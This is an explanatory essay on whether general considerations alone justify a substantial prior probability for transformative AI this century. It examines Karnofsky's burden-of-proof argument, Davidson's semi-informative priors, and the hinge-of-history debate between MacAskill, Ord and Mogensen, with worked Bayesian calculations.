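# Can a high prior for transformative AI this century be justified before looking at AI itself?

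## What is being claimed, and what does "before looking at AI" mean?

Transformative artificial intelligence (AI) is AI powerful enough to bring about a qualitatively different future, much as the industrial revolution did. Most attempts to forecast it start from evidence about AI itself, such as what present systems can do, how quickly they improve, and how much computing power goes into building them. Some researchers first ask what probability a reasonable person would give to transformative AI from general considerations alone, such as how long people have been trying to build it or how the world economy has grown over the long run, and only then turn to the evidence about AI. A prior is the probability someone gives to a claim before taking a specified body of evidence into account, and a posterior is the probability they give it afterwards.

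Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of the grantmaking organisation Open Philanthropy, made a claim of this kind in 2021. In *Forecasting transformative AI*, a blog post about the burden of proof for such forecasts, he wrote that transformative AI, or some equally momentous event, is "somewhat likely this century, even before we examine details of AI research". He was responding to a view he had often met, and at first shared, that expecting transformative AI this century is wild and therefore requires extremely good arguments.

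Karnofsky thinks this reaction usually rests on a simple, unstated comparison. When a founder says a new company will be the next Google, listeners balk because almost none of the many startups end up like Google. When someone says college will be obsolete in ten years, they balk because college has been far from obsolete for hundreds of years. When a presidential candidate promises to bring both sides together, they balk because partisanship has worsened for decades and many earlier candidates promised the same. In each case, the comparison gives the claim a low starting probability and shows what the speaker needs to explain, which is why this startup, decade or candidate is different from the others.

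This turns "too wild" from a feeling into a probability with a stated reason that anyone can evaluate. Karnofsky considers several possible reasons for a low prior: only one of very many centuries can be the most important, people have tried and failed to build such AI for decades, the world economy has grown by a few percent a year for two hundred years, and enthusiasts have overpromised before. He argues that each gives a weaker case for a low prior than it seems to.

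### Transformative AI, PASTA and AGI

The forecasts that bear on this question do not all concern the same event. Open Philanthropy used the term "transformative AI", which Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined as AI that brings on a transition at least as significant as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Under his more detailed version, AI systems could qualify by doing, unaided, everything that human scientists do in developing some other technology that drives such a transition. They could also qualify by performing, at about the cost of employing people, the tasks that made up most of the world's full-time jobs in 2016 or earned more than half of its wages. Surveillance or autonomous weapons would count too, if they became advanced enough to drive the transition themselves. Karnofsky called even this version far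 from precise. A determined reader could still argue that the software of the past eighty years has already changed the world as much as the steam engine did.

In 2021 Karnofsky concentrated on one route to transformative AI, the Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement (PASTA). PASTA means AI, whether one system or a collection of them, that can do essentially all the human work needed to speed up science and technology. In *Forecasting Transformative AI, Part 1*, he says the supply of human minds now limits innovation. PASTA would remove that limit, because AI systems could work on making more and better AI systems, which would then have more ideas and repeat the process.

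Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a more demanding idea. Tom Davidson's 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, defines it as one or more computer programs that can match any human at virtually every cognitive task, without costing more than the human would. This definition depends on ability and cost, not on any effect on the world.

Karnofsky treats AGI as including PASTA, since programs that can do virtually any cognitive task can do research. But a set of systems could automate research and still be poor at other things. He therefore notes that Davidson's probabilities are for AGI and that the figure for transformative AI could be higher. That is reasonable as a rule of thumb, but it does not make the AGI figure a strict minimum. AGI could arrive this century without the great transition happening by 2100, for example if a laboratory built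 it in 2099 or governments forbade people to use it. In 2016, Karnofsky wrote that AGI would likely, though not definitely, meet the broad definition of transformative AI. The economic studies he cites forecast a different event, explosive growth, in which the world economy grows by more than 30% a year.

Changing the definition of an event can move a forecast by decades. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in the autumn of 2023. They asked some when unaided machines would be able to accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and others when machines would be able to do the same for every occupation. Although the two events sound nearly identical, the combined answers reached a 50% chance in 2047 for tasks and in 2116 for occupations. The combined forecast therefore makes the event more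 likely than not this century under the first wording, and less likely than not under the second.

Grace and colleagues do not know what explains the gap. The people asked about occupations had first considered four particular jobs and then tried to think of one that would be among the last to be automated, which may have made them more cautious. Only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The form of the question also mattered, even when the definition stayed the same. Researchers who named a year for a given probability put the 50% date for tasks 17 years away, while those who named a probability for a given year put it 34 years away. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, also reports that forecasts vary with the framing. It defines AGI by measurable task performance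 and leaves economic transformation out of the definition.

In *AI Timelines*, Karnofsky puts figures for several of these events in one table and says in a footnote that he is simplifying. He argues that every event in the table requires something at least as capable as PASTA, so the figures should, if anything, be too low for PASTA. He is probably right about the direction of the error, but its size is hard to judge when estimates for two near-synonyms can differ by about seventy years.

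### Bayes' rule and the burden of proof

Bayes' rule says how a prior should change when evidence comes in. It is easiest to use with odds. A probability of 20% is odds of 1 to 4, because there is one chance for the claim to every four against it. The rule is then a multiplication:

$$\text{posterior odds} = \text{prior odds} \times \text{likelihood ratio}$$

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false.

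The chiffchaff and the willow warbler are small birds that look very much alike, except that chiffchaffs tend to have dark legs and willow warblers pale ones. Suppose a wood has one chiffchaff for every nine willow warblers, and 90% of chiffchaffs but only 15% of willow warblers have dark legs. A walker sees one of these birds with dark legs. The prior odds that it is a chiffchaff are 1 to 9, and the likelihood ratio is 90% divided by 15%, or 6. The posterior odds are therefore 6 to 9, a probability of 40%, so the bird is still more likely to be a willow warbler. In a wood with equal numbers of the two, the odds that a dark-legged bird is a chiffchaff would be 6 to 1, a probability of about 86%.

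We can measure a burden of proof by the likelihood ratio needed to get from the prior to the conclusion, which is how many times more probable the remaining evidence must be if the claim is true than if it is false. To end at two thirds (odds of 2 to 1), someone who starts at 1 in 1,000 needs a ratio of about 2,000, while someone who starts at 20% needs a ratio of 8.

Karnofsky makes a related complaint about all "too wild" objections. Presumably some people will live in the most important century, he says, and we should distrust any reasoning that would reliably lead them to deny it. This is a fair complaint against someone who refuses to look at the evidence, but it applies less to someone who starts from a low prior, because strong enough evidence can overcome a low prior. Karnofsky worries that such evidence will not always be available when it is needed. He may be right, but a low prior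 also protects people in ordinary centuries from believing that theirs is the exception, and there could be far more of them.

The odds of 1 to 9 came from someone's count of the birds. That person had a vaguer opinion about the wood before counting, and the count changed it, so the walker's prior was the counter's posterior. Any prior that people actually use is likewise a posterior from earlier evidence. Nobody has a probability for transformative AI that rests on no knowledge, because without some knowledge the words "computer" and "economy" would mean nothing to them. "Before looking at AI" can therefore only mean that someone has divided up what they know, putting some of it into the prior and keeping the rest for later.

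A perfectly consistent reasoner who counts every piece of evidence once will reach the same answer wherever the line is drawn. People are not perfectly consistent, and their usual mistake is to count something twice. If whoever counted the birds in the wood had told them apart by their legs, and some chiffchaffs had pale ones, the walker could not simply multiply by 6, because the count would already have used leg colour. Stating where the line is makes such mistakes easier to catch.

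### Davidson's line

Davidson explains more fully than most where he draws the line. He asks the reader to imagine going into isolation in 1956, the year of the Dartmouth meeting usually considered the start of AI as a field. The isolated person receives only a yearly message saying how much effort has gone into AI research and that nobody has yet built AGI. Davidson then asks what probability this person should give to AGI by some later date.

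The line does not put some subjects on one side and other subjects on the other. It runs through the middle of each:

| Subject | Admitted to the prior | Set aside for later |
|---|---|---|
| The field | Its founding in 1956 with AGI as an explicit aim, and the record of other sciences | Its methods and achievements |
| Effort | Years, researchers and computing power spent so far, with projections | Estimates of how much computing power AGI would need |
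| Results | No AGI by the end of 2020 | How far along the road researchers have come, and how fast they are moving |
| Expert opinion | AGI is feasible in principle | When AGI will arrive |

Davidson also allows the expectation that AGI would have a massive impact on society, and some common-sense limits on what a reasonable forecast can look like. For instance, success in the next year should seem less likely after 500 years of sustained but failed effort than after 50. Davidson excludes comparisons between AI systems and the brain, theorems from computer science, and even the claim, mild in 2021, that AGI would not arrive before 2023 because the best systems were still some way from it.

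Davidson draws the line there because he wants to compare AI research with earlier ambitious projects, an approach forecasters call the outside view, without having to judge what steps remain before AGI. He concedes that for some people, the evidence he leaves out is the most important. That evidence was mixed in 2021. The shortcomings of AI systems at the time made him think his probabilities of AGI in the next few years were too high, but surveys of AI researchers gave higher probabilities than his for the coming decades.

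The person in isolation knows a fair amount about AI. Davidson allows in a footnote that nobody in 1956 could have known whether AI would become a serious, lasting science or a short-lived fad, but he tells the isolated person which it became. He also includes the experts' opinion that AGI is feasible, which he takes from *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), a survey of 352 machine-learning researchers. He leaves out their answers about when they expected it, which were the survey's main subject. It is harder to say whether general reasons can really be kept apart from AI evidence in this way, but Davidson at least discloses his exceptions.

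Davidson also points out that his prior is technically already a posterior, since it takes account of the failure to build AGI by the end of 2020. His model uses Bayes' theorem to adjust the weights on different rules for projecting AGI in light of that failure. Suppose that two rules start with equal weight, and that the first had given a 50% chance of no AGI by the end of 2020 while the second had given 25%. The failure is twice as probable under the first rule, so the odds between them move from 1:1 to 2:1, and the weights become 67% and 33%.

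That step counts the failure once, but Davidson may have unintentionally counted it a second time when he chose the prior. Replying to a reader's related question under *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines*, a shorter presentation of the work, he granted that knowing AGI had not arrived might have influenced the range he chose for the difficulty of the problem, a range that was supposed to describe expectations before any research began. If it did, he added, the range was too conservative. Any prior constructed in 2021 to represent the outlook of 1956 is open to this doubt, because it is hard to set aside what one already knows.

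### Three strengths of the claim

"Somewhat likely" has no number attached, and readers could take it in at least three ways.

The weakest reading of the claim is that general reasons remove a strong presumption against transformative AI this century. Defending it requires showing only that the arguments for starting at 1 in 1,000 or lower fail, not that transformative AI is probable. Ordinary evidence about AI can then settle the matter, without a likelihood ratio in the thousands. But refuting those arguments would leave open what the prior should be, including whether it should be high.

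A stronger reading is that general reasons alone support a substantial probability, something like 20%. Anyone who claims this has to give a positive argument for a specific figure and defend the choices behind it. Davidson offers such an argument, and his central estimate for AGI by 2100 is 20%. The strongest reading is that general reasons alone make transformative AI more likely than not this century.

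Karnofsky argues at length for the weakest of these. For the second he relies mainly on Davidson, whose probabilities he describes as lower than his own but not much lower, and he infers that the evidence about AI does not need to be extremely strong. If we treat AGI and transformative AI as the same event, moving from Davidson's 20% to Karnofsky's own figure for 2100 requires the ratio of 8 worked out above. Evidence that strong is still substantial, but it is far weaker than a ratio of 2,000 would require.

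Karnofsky does not argue for the strongest reading, though it is easy to think he does. His own estimate, about two thirds by 2100, appears near the top of the post that discusses priors, among the beliefs he says he will defend. He also promised in the post on PASTA that the next posts would show it to be more likely than not this century, but that promise covered all of those posts, including the ones about AI research. He later called the two-thirds figure his "overall conclusion", and the accompanying table separates probability estimates from angles on the burden of proof. Under probability estimates he lists a survey of AI researchers, which he reads as implying about 70% by 2100, and a method that estimates the cost of training an AI model as big as a human brain, which gives about 80%. The angles on the burden of proof are the number of centuries, the decades of effort, economic history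 and the record of past hype.

The order in which he came to his views fits this division. In 2016 Karnofsky already put the chance of transformative AI within twenty years at 10% or more. He based this forecast chiefly on long conversations with a few AI researchers about recent progress and the remaining technical problems. He also argued more generally that another transition of this size would not be unprecedented, since there had been two in about 10,000 years. An objection to the two-thirds figure may therefore concern only his reading of AI research and not affect his prior, for which he gave no single number of his own.

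## Does the number of centuries make it unlikely that ours is special?

Karnofsky's biggest past hesitation about his own view was that only one of a great many centuries can be the most important in human history, so the chance that it is this one looks tiny.

In 2021 Karnofsky gave this century a 15–30% chance of being the most important "in one sense or another", and he works through the objection to his own estimate. Humans have existed for 50,000 to 5 million years, depending on which ancestors count as human, or 500 to 50,000 centuries. If the future is about as long as the past, the total is about 1,000 to 100,000 centuries.

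| Assumption | Centuries in all | Chance that ours is the most important |
|---|---|---|
| Humans began 50,000 years ago, and the future is as long as the past | 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Humans began 5 million years ago, and the future is as long as the past | 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Civilisation lasts for billions of years | Tens of millions | Less than 1 in 10 million |

The last row is awkward for Karnofsky, because he thinks civilisation could last that long. This century's choices would matter so much because the future could last billions of years, but a future that long also makes this century a smaller part of civilisation's history.

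Every figure in the table depends on the assumption that all centuries are equally likely to be the most important. Most of the debate has been about whether that assumption is reasonable.

### MacAskill's argument

The philosopher Derek Parfit wrote that "we live during the hinge of history". The hinge of history hypothesis is that people alive now are living at the most influential time there will ever be. William MacAskill, a philosopher at Oxford, argued against it in *Are we living at the most influential time in history?* (2019), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. He later rewrote the argument as a paper, published in a 2022 book about Parfit's work.

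*Are we living at the hinge of history?* (MacAskill 2020) begins with someone who wants the distant future to go well and must choose between spending money now and investing it for later people to spend. At a return of 5% a year, the sum would be 17,000 times as large after 200 years, so spending now needs a justification, such as unusually good opportunities that will not come again. MacAskill therefore defines the influence of a time as how much good a person could expect to do then by spending a unit of resources directly instead of investing it.

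Under this definition, influence depends on knowledge. If a hunter-gatherer had a chance to shape the whole human future but had no way of knowing it, MacAskill would call the moment pivotal but not influential.

MacAskill knows of two views that would make the present the hinge of history. The first is that the risk of human extinction is unusually high now and will later fall. The second, which he calls value lock-in, is that people will soon invent a technology that lets whoever controls it fix their values permanently. The usual candidate is AI more intelligent than humans.

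He argues against both from a very low prior. In 2019 he supposed a 0.01% chance that civilisation lasts a trillion years. That alone gives an expected future of 1 million centuries, so he put the prior at 1 in 1 million, or 1 in 100,000 if the most influential century could only fall in the first tenth of history. He later called this a mistake in presentation. In March 2020 he restated the rule: if civilisation lasts for *n* centuries, the prior that ours is the most influential is 1/*n*.

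The paper applies the same rule to people. It rests on the self-sampling assumption, which says that before looking at the evidence, you should regard yourself as equally likely to be any of the people who ever live. A Scot who knows nothing else should therefore put the chance of being among the 100 funniest people in Scotland at 100 in 5.4 million. MacAskill estimates that the Earth should stay habitable for about a billion years, which at a billion people per century would mean 10,000 trillion people to come. If humanity also settled one star in a thousand in the Milky Way at the same density, there would be a trillion trillion. In that case, the chance of being among the million most influential people is one in a million trillion, about the same as being dealt three royal flushes in a row.

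Strong evidence can overcome a low prior, as MacAskill says himself. Any particular order of a shuffled pack of cards is astronomically improbable, yet we believe our eyes when we see one. But if the cards come out in perfect order, we suspect that nobody shuffled them. MacAskill thinks that seeming to live at the hinge of history is like seeing the perfect order, because bad reasoning is a fairly likely alternative explanation. People notice the importance of their own time more easily than that of other times. Early Christians and the people who lived through the Reformation or the world wars could all have thought that everything depended on them. In the 2019 post, MacAskill supposes that one of the past hundred centuries would have had signs this convincing without being the hinge. The signs would then be at most 100 times as probable at the hinge as in other centuries, which would raise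 a prior of 1 in 100,000 to only about 1 in 1,000.

MacAskill's other argument, which does not need a prior, is that people's influence has grown over time, mainly because their knowledge and opportunities have. An educated European in 1600 believed that witches could summon storms and that piles of straw produced mice. Such a person could not have known how long the future might be or done anything about an asteroid, and held moral views that we now find appalling. We would rather that person had passed their money on to us. Even in 1970, nobody had worked out that a nuclear winter was possible. Knowledge should keep growing, so we should expect later people to be more influential than we are.

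### Ord's prior

In the comments on the 2019 post, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord agreed that the evidence could not overcome a prior as low as MacAskill's, but thought it was wrong to spread the probability evenly over centuries. If humanity dies out, or someone fixes its values for good, nothing in a later century can decide its fate. The chance that a given century contains the decisive event should therefore fall as we look further ahead.

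To put a number on this, Ord used a rule from the eighteenth-century mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. Suppose an event has the same chance of happening in every period, but we have no idea what that chance is and treat every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After *n* periods without the event, the chance that it happens in the next one is

$$\frac{1}{n+2}$$

Ord prefers a variant that gives more weight to chances near 0 and near 1, with the formula 1/(2*n* + 2). *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 2,000 centuries. If nothing decisive has happened yet, the chance of a decisive event this century is about 1 in 2,000 by Laplace's rule and 1 in 4,000 by Ord's variant.

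He then measured history in lives instead of years. By his estimate, about a twentieth of all the people who have ever lived are alive now, so the coming century amounts to a twentieth of human history so far. That raises the figures to about 5% and 2.5%, and he thought the available evidence could easily push them above 10%.

MacAskill had several objections. Laplace's rule works badly for other superlatives: the first person ever to live would have to give a 50% chance to being the strongest person ever, even if billions were sure to follow. The answer also depends on whether one starts counting at the origin of mammals, of *Homo sapiens* or of industry. And the probabilities need not add up. If there will be exactly three people, one of them must be the most influential, but the rule gives a total of only three quarters:

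$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{1}{3} + \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{2}{3}\cdot\frac{1}{4} = \frac{3}{4}$$

MacAskill's more basic objection was that he and Ord were talking about different claims. Ord had given a prior for a lock-in or an extinction this century, while MacAskill wanted a prior for our living at the most influential time ever.

Ord accepted that his rule was unsuitable for strength or beauty when the total population is known. He meant it for events whose early occurrence rules out later ones. He also objected that MacAskill's method gave extinction or permanent lock-in in the next century almost no chance before anyone had studied the dangers. It is odd to treat an estimate of how many people might live around other stars as evidence that nuclear war cannot end humanity.

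The most damaging point against Ord's figures came from a reader who asked how likely his prior made it that the most influential century was already over. Ord replied that the probability was "quite high". Counting in centuries, Laplace's rule gives only a 1 in 2,001 chance that 2,000 centuries would pass without the event. Ord said that this reflects poorly on the prior, though he did not think it quite ruled the prior out.

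It also weakens Ord's fallback suggestion that someone unsure which prior to use could mix the two and still end up with a substantial probability. The uneventful past is evidence about which prior is better. Suppose we start with equal confidence in Laplace's rule and in a rule that makes decisive events so rare that we should expect none by now. Counting in lives, with a present-day century as the unit, history so far is 20 units long. Laplace's rule gives a 1 in 21 chance of 20 uneventful units, so our confidence in it falls from 1 in 2 to 1 in 22. It also gives a 1 in 22 chance of a decisive event in the next unit, and multiplying the two gives about 1 in 480, or 0.2%. Counting in centuries, the same calculation gives about 1 in 4 million. When a commenter raised this kind of problem, Ord granted that it might shrink or remove the effect of mixing.

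That makes 5% hard to defend as a starting point, but it doesn't undermine Ord's more modest claim that earlier times deserve more weight than later ones. MacAskill was sympathetic to it.

### How surprising is it to be early?

Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, approached the same problem differently in 2020. If humanity has a vast future, it is already an enormous coincidence that we are among the very first people who will ever live. Once we accept that we are this early, he argued, it is not much more surprising that we are also influential.

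A reader called Lukas put this into numbers in the exchange that followed MacAskill's reply, *The outside-view argument (in response to your first argument)*. Suppose that 10<sup>100</sup> people will ever live. Let *H* be the 10 billion most influential of them and *E* the 100 billion earliest. A person picked at random has a 10<sup>−90</sup> chance of being in *H* and a 10<sup>−89</sup> chance of being in *E*. For someone we know to be early, Bayes' rule gives

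$$P(H \mid E) = \frac{P(E \mid H) \times 10^{-90}}{10^{-89}} = \frac{P(E \mid H)}{10}$$

The astronomical numbers cancel, leaving *P*(*E* | *H*), the share of the most influential people we should expect to be among the earliest 100 billion. If we expect that share to be only 1%, a given early person has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being among the most influential.

The calculation does not determine what the share should be. If influence did not depend on when people live, the share would be 10<sup>−89</sup> and the prior would again be tiny. But we have good reasons to think that timing matters. Earlier people can affect later ones but not the reverse, and a lock-in would leave later people with less to decide. The growth of knowledge favours later people, but it would have to favour them overwhelmingly to bring the share anywhere near 10<sup>−89</sup>.

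MacAskill called Lukas's statement of the issue "exactly right". He agreed that being early is "an enormous update", though a smaller one than Ord's prior implies, partly because he would count all conscious beings, not just humans, which makes us less early. He still preferred to start from the even spread and treat our earliness as evidence, because that shows how much the conclusion depends on it. For people who believe we live at the hinge of history, he said, earliness supports that belief far more than the familiar arguments about when AGI will come.

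Another commenter found even that misleading. Bacteria have outnumbered humans by more than a trillion trillion to one, so being human is also extremely unlikely, but nobody has to account for that before studying the risks of biological weapons. We already know that we are human and roughly when we live. This argument seems right for questions about a specific event this century, because the number of people alive in the year 1,000,000 has very little bearing on what engineers can build by 2100.

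### Mogensen's objections

People today are unusually early only if the future is long. MacAskill includes a long future in his definition of the hypothesis, which says that we are among the most influential people out of a "truly astronomical number" who will ever live. Andreas Mogensen, another Oxford philosopher, thinks this departs from Parfit's concern. Parfit called the present dangerous because humanity might not survive it. In *The hinge of history hypothesis*, Mogensen (2022) points out that anyone who knew MacAskill's version to be true would have no reason to worry about extinction this century, because a vast future would be guaranteed.

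Mogensen suggests requiring only that the *expected* future population be astronomical, which is compatible with a serious risk of extinction. Suppose that humanity has an even chance of lasting 10 more centuries or 1 million. If it lasts only 10, the chance that ours is the most influential of them is 1 in 10, so the overall chance is at least 1 in 20. The prior should be the average of 1/*N*, where *N* is the unknown number of centuries, and short futures contribute most to that average. Dividing 1 by the average of *N* would instead give about 1 in 500,000, because long futures dominate the average of *N*.

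On Mogensen's numbers, if there is a 10% chance that the present generation of 7.7 billion people is the last, the prior for being among the million most influential people still to come is at least 1 in 77,000. That is more than ten trillion times MacAskill's prior of one in a million trillion.

The mathematics of Mogensen's correction is sound, but almost all of the extra probability comes from futures in which hardly anyone lives after us. The correction does not make it more likely that we are at the hinge of a long history. MacAskill had already told earlier critics that he was making no claim about how long the future will be, only that it is very unlikely both that the future is vast and that we are among its most influential people. Mogensen's correction does not change the low prior for that joint claim. They disagree over whether people who believe in the hinge of history are committed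 to the joint claim. Those who expect a permanent lock-in of values followed by a galactic civilisation do seem to be committed to it.

Mogensen's objections to the argument from growing influence are stronger. MacAskill needs people today to be more influential than anyone before them, but by his own first argument that is improbable too, given that at least 100 billion people have lived. It is also odd to say that later people have more influence when earlier people shaped the world they live in. MacAskill can say this only because he excludes the good people do by investing, and he does not clearly distinguish investment from direct spending. He counts time spent on increasing the number of altruists as investment, but seems to count shaping a society's values through its religious institutions as direct spending.

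The comparison may also be the wrong one for MacAskill's purpose. To decide between spending and saving, we need to know which would do more good if we chose it now. Mogensen imagines that the benefits of direct spending and of investing have always risen at exactly the same rate. Influence in MacAskill's sense would then have grown throughout history without giving anyone a reason to save.

MacAskill also considers a narrower claim, that we are among the most influential people of the next 1,000 years, since we may be unable to pass money on for longer than that. Before looking at the evidence, he finds this much more plausible, though still unlikely. Ben Snodin, in *Some initial thoughts on "Are We Living At The Hinge Of History"?*, calculates that if one 20-year period in the next 1,000 years is the right time to spend, the prior probability that we are in it is 1 in 50. This justifies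 some scepticism, but ordinary evidence can overcome it.

### Karnofsky's correction

In *All Possible Views About Humanity's Future Are Wild*, Karnofsky accepts that living at the hinge of history would be strange, but argues that the alternatives are strange too. He asks the reader to imagine someone who thinks that humanity will settle the galaxy, but that civilisations will fall and rise again along the way and the whole process will take 100,000 years. On a timeline of the galaxy's billions of years, the difference between this view and his own is less than a pixel wide. Both put us at the very beginning of the change from a nearly lifeless galaxy to a populated one.

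To avoid that conclusion, one has to be nearly certain that humanity and its descendants, including any AI systems, will never spread through the galaxy. Karnofsky notes that space settlement may be impossible, people may not want it, humanity may destroy itself, or someone else may get there first. He puts the combined probability of these and the other possibilities he lists above 50%, but he thinks that being nearly certain that one of them will hold would take extraordinary confidence about technology and human choices.

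This is persuasive about our era, but it does not single out our century. The next 100,000 years contain 1,000 centuries, and someone who thinks the decisive one will come in 60,000 years can accept everything Karnofsky says about the galaxy.

His revised prior reflects this. Karnofsky thinks it reasonable to expect humanity to launch a stable, galaxy-wide civilisation within the next 1,000 centuries, or to give a 10% chance to its doing so within the next 100. Spread evenly, both come to the same figure:

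$$\frac{100\%}{1{,}000} = \frac{10\%}{100} = \frac{1}{1{,}000}$$

This is far above 1 in 10 million, though no higher than the most generous row of his first calculation. In the first case, it also depends on the launch being practically certain. In the post about the galaxy, he gives humanity less than an even chance of ever spreading that far. Combining the two estimates brings the figure below 1 in 2,000.

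Karnofsky concedes that 1 in 1,000 is still about 100 times lower than the probabilities he wants to defend. Those probabilities, 15–30%, are actually 150 to 300 times higher. To reach them, the remaining evidence would need a likelihood ratio of roughly 180 to 430. Karnofsky tries to close some of this gap with further signs that the present century is unusual, including economic growth too fast to last for long and how recently people began working on AI.

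MacAskill's estimate ends up surprisingly close to Karnofsky's. In his paper, MacAskill grants that two facts make our time special: everyone lives on a single planet, and the economy is growing too fast to continue at that pace. In the 2019 post, after weighing considerations like these, he had put his probability for the hinge at between 0.1% and 1%, although he called the range "very made-up and very unstable". Karnofsky's 1 in 1,000 is the bottom of that range. The two began several orders of magnitude apart mainly because MacAskill counts our unusual position as evidence, while Karnofsky builds much of it into the prior. As with the birds in the wood, both methods should give the same answer if each counts the evidence exactly once.

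### The most important century and a transformative one

All these figures are for a claim that only one century can satisfy, and "Transformative AI arrives this century" is not such a claim. Similarly, only one day of the year can be the wettest, so the chance that it is tomorrow is about 1 in 365, but that is the wrong figure for the chance of rain tomorrow.

The agricultural and industrial revolutions happened thousands of years apart, so at least one of them took place outside the most important century. AI could likewise change the world as much as the steam engine did and still matter less than something that happens in 2600.

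MacAskill defines influence by how much a well-meaning person could achieve with a given sum of money, which separates the two claims further. He says we might be at "a really transformative moment" and still not be especially influential, if we understood too little to use our money well. So transformative AI could arrive in 2060 without making the hinge of history hypothesis true.

A low prior for the most important century therefore limits the probability of transformative AI only if we add a premise about how often the second would bring about the first. Let *q* be the chance that this century is the most important one if transformative AI arrives in it. Then

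$$P(\text{transformative AI}) \le \frac{P(\text{most important century})}{q}$$

Karnofsky's estimates make *q* fairly high. If transformative AI comes this century, he gives at least a 50% chance that humans soon stop being the main force in world events. If that happens, he gives at least a 50% chance that whatever replaces them can create a stable galactic civilisation lasting billions of years. Multiplying these gives a *q* of at least 25%. Someone who accepts that value and the prior of 1 in 1,000 can give transformative AI this century a probability of at most 0.4% before further evidence. The limit rises to 10% if *q* is 1%, and disappears if *q* is 0.1%.

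The objection therefore has most force against people who expect AI to settle the future permanently, and MacAskill uses it against them. He says that anyone who finds it hard to believe that we are among the most influential people ever must reject the account of superintelligence associated with the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, in which the first AI far beyond human intelligence determines everything that follows. But someone can reject the claim that the AI's effects would be permanent, or that nothing as important could happen later, and still expect the AI to arrive.

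If the only reason for doubt is the number of centuries, the high value of *q* is the better part to give up. The number of centuries bears directly on whether any one of them outranks all the others, but it has no obvious bearing on how hard it is to automate research. A high *q* also depends on beliefs about what advanced AI would do and how long its effects would last, which are at least as speculative as a date for its arrival.

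So the count of centuries doesn't justify starting at 1 in 1,000 or lower for transformative AI, or starting high. If we count past transitions instead, two in about 10,000 years is a rate of 2% a century. That is twenty times Karnofsky's figure for the most important century but still well short of "somewhat likely", and it covers transitions of any kind. Using this rate also means assuming that this century is like the other hundred, although in almost all of those nobody was trying to build a thinking machine.

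## What do decades of trying without success imply?

People have been trying to build a thinking machine since at least 1956, and the failure of able researchers to produce AGI in that time is a common reason to doubt that it will come soon. Whether their failure supports that doubt depends on how long we should have expected the work to take. Ten minutes without steam is a reason to suspect that a kettle is broken, but ten minutes without a shoot is no reason to give up on an acorn, because acorns take much longer than that to sprout.

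Davidson treats each year of AI research as a trial that could have produced AGI but did not, then calculates how likely AGI is in future years given those failures.

### Laplace's rule

He begins with Laplace's puzzle of how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow if you know only that it has risen on each of the *N* days so far. Dividing sunrises by days gives 100%, which is far too confident after three days. Laplace's rule, which Ord applied to the most important century, instead gives (*N* + 1)/(*N* + 2), or 80% after three sunrises.

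In the case of AGI, every trial so far has failed. If *p* is the yearly chance of success, the probability of *n* failures in a row is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>, so each failure shifts belief towards smaller values of *p*. With every value of *p* equally likely at the start, the chance of success next year is the average value of *p* after that shift:

$$\frac{\int_0^1 p(1-p)^n\,dp}{\int_0^1 (1-p)^n\,dp} = \frac{1}{n+2}$$

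Counting from the Dartmouth meeting, there were 64 failures by the end of 2020, so the chance of success in 2021 was 1 in 66. The chance of failure in all 16 years from 2021 to 2036 is

$$\frac{65}{66}\times\frac{66}{67}\times\cdots\times\frac{80}{81} = \frac{65}{81} \approx 80\%$$

which leaves a 20% chance of AGI by 2036. If we continue the calculation to 2100, it gives 55%. Anyone who trusted Laplace's rule could therefore claim that AGI was more likely than not this century without knowing anything about how AI works.

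Davidson rejects the rule because of what it implies for 1956. Before any failures, it gives a 50% chance of AGI in the first year of research and a 91% chance within ten years:

$$1 - \frac{1}{2}\times\frac{2}{3}\times\cdots\times\frac{10}{11} = \frac{10}{11}$$

Nobody who knew how long ambitious research usually takes should have believed that. The ten-year figure also depends on the length of a trial, which shouldn't matter. It rises to 99% if each trial lasts a month and falls to 83% if each lasts two years. By 2020 there have been so many failures that the length hardly matters, and monthly and yearly trials both give 20% by 2036. But 20% is still too high, because a more sensible starting belief, updated on the same 64 years of failure, would give a lower probability.

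### A rule with four inputs

Laplace's formula has a simple interpretation. It is the share of successes in your record if, before the first real trial, you had already imagined one success and one failure. Davidson keeps this device but changes the numbers. Suppose the imaginary record contains *v* successes in *gv* trials. The chance of success on the first real trial, which he calls the first-trial probability, is then 1/*g*. After *n* real failures the record shows *v* successes in *gv* + *n* trials, so the chance of success on the next trial is

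$$\frac{v}{gv+n} = \frac{1}{g+n/v}$$

Anyone using this rule must choose the first-trial probability, the number of imaginary or "virtual" successes, the date from which to count failures, and what counts as a trial. Here a trial is a calendar year, though Davidson also defines trials by growth in research effort and in computing power.

The number of virtual successes controls how quickly failure reduces the estimate. Suppose the first-trial probability is 1/100 and 50 years pass without success. With a tenth of a virtual success, the yearly chance falls to 1/600. Davidson considers this an overreaction, since 50 failures are not very surprising if each year had a 1% chance. With ten virtual successes, it falls only to 1/105, as if we had known almost exactly how hard the problem was before anyone started. He prefers values between a half and one, and mostly uses one, which brings the chance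 down to 1/150.

With one virtual success, the chance of success after *n* failures is 1/(*g* + *n*), and the chance of another failure is (*g* + *n* − 1)/(*g* + *n*). To find the chance that the next *m* trials all fail, we multiply:

$$\frac{g+n-1}{g+n}\times\frac{g+n}{g+n+1}\times\cdots\times\frac{g+n+m-2}{g+n+m-1} = \frac{g+n-1}{g+n+m-1}$$

Each denominator cancels the next numerator, so only the first numerator and the last denominator survive. Subtracting the result from 1 gives the chance of at least one success:

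$$P(\text{success in the next } m \text{ trials}) = \frac{m}{g+n+m-1}$$

Laplace's rule sets *g* to 2, while Davidson's central choice is 300. With *g* at 300, the chance of success after 64 failures is 4.2% (16/379) in the 16 years to 2036 and about 18% (80/443) in the 80 years to 2100. With half a virtual success, the figures are 3.6% and about 15%.

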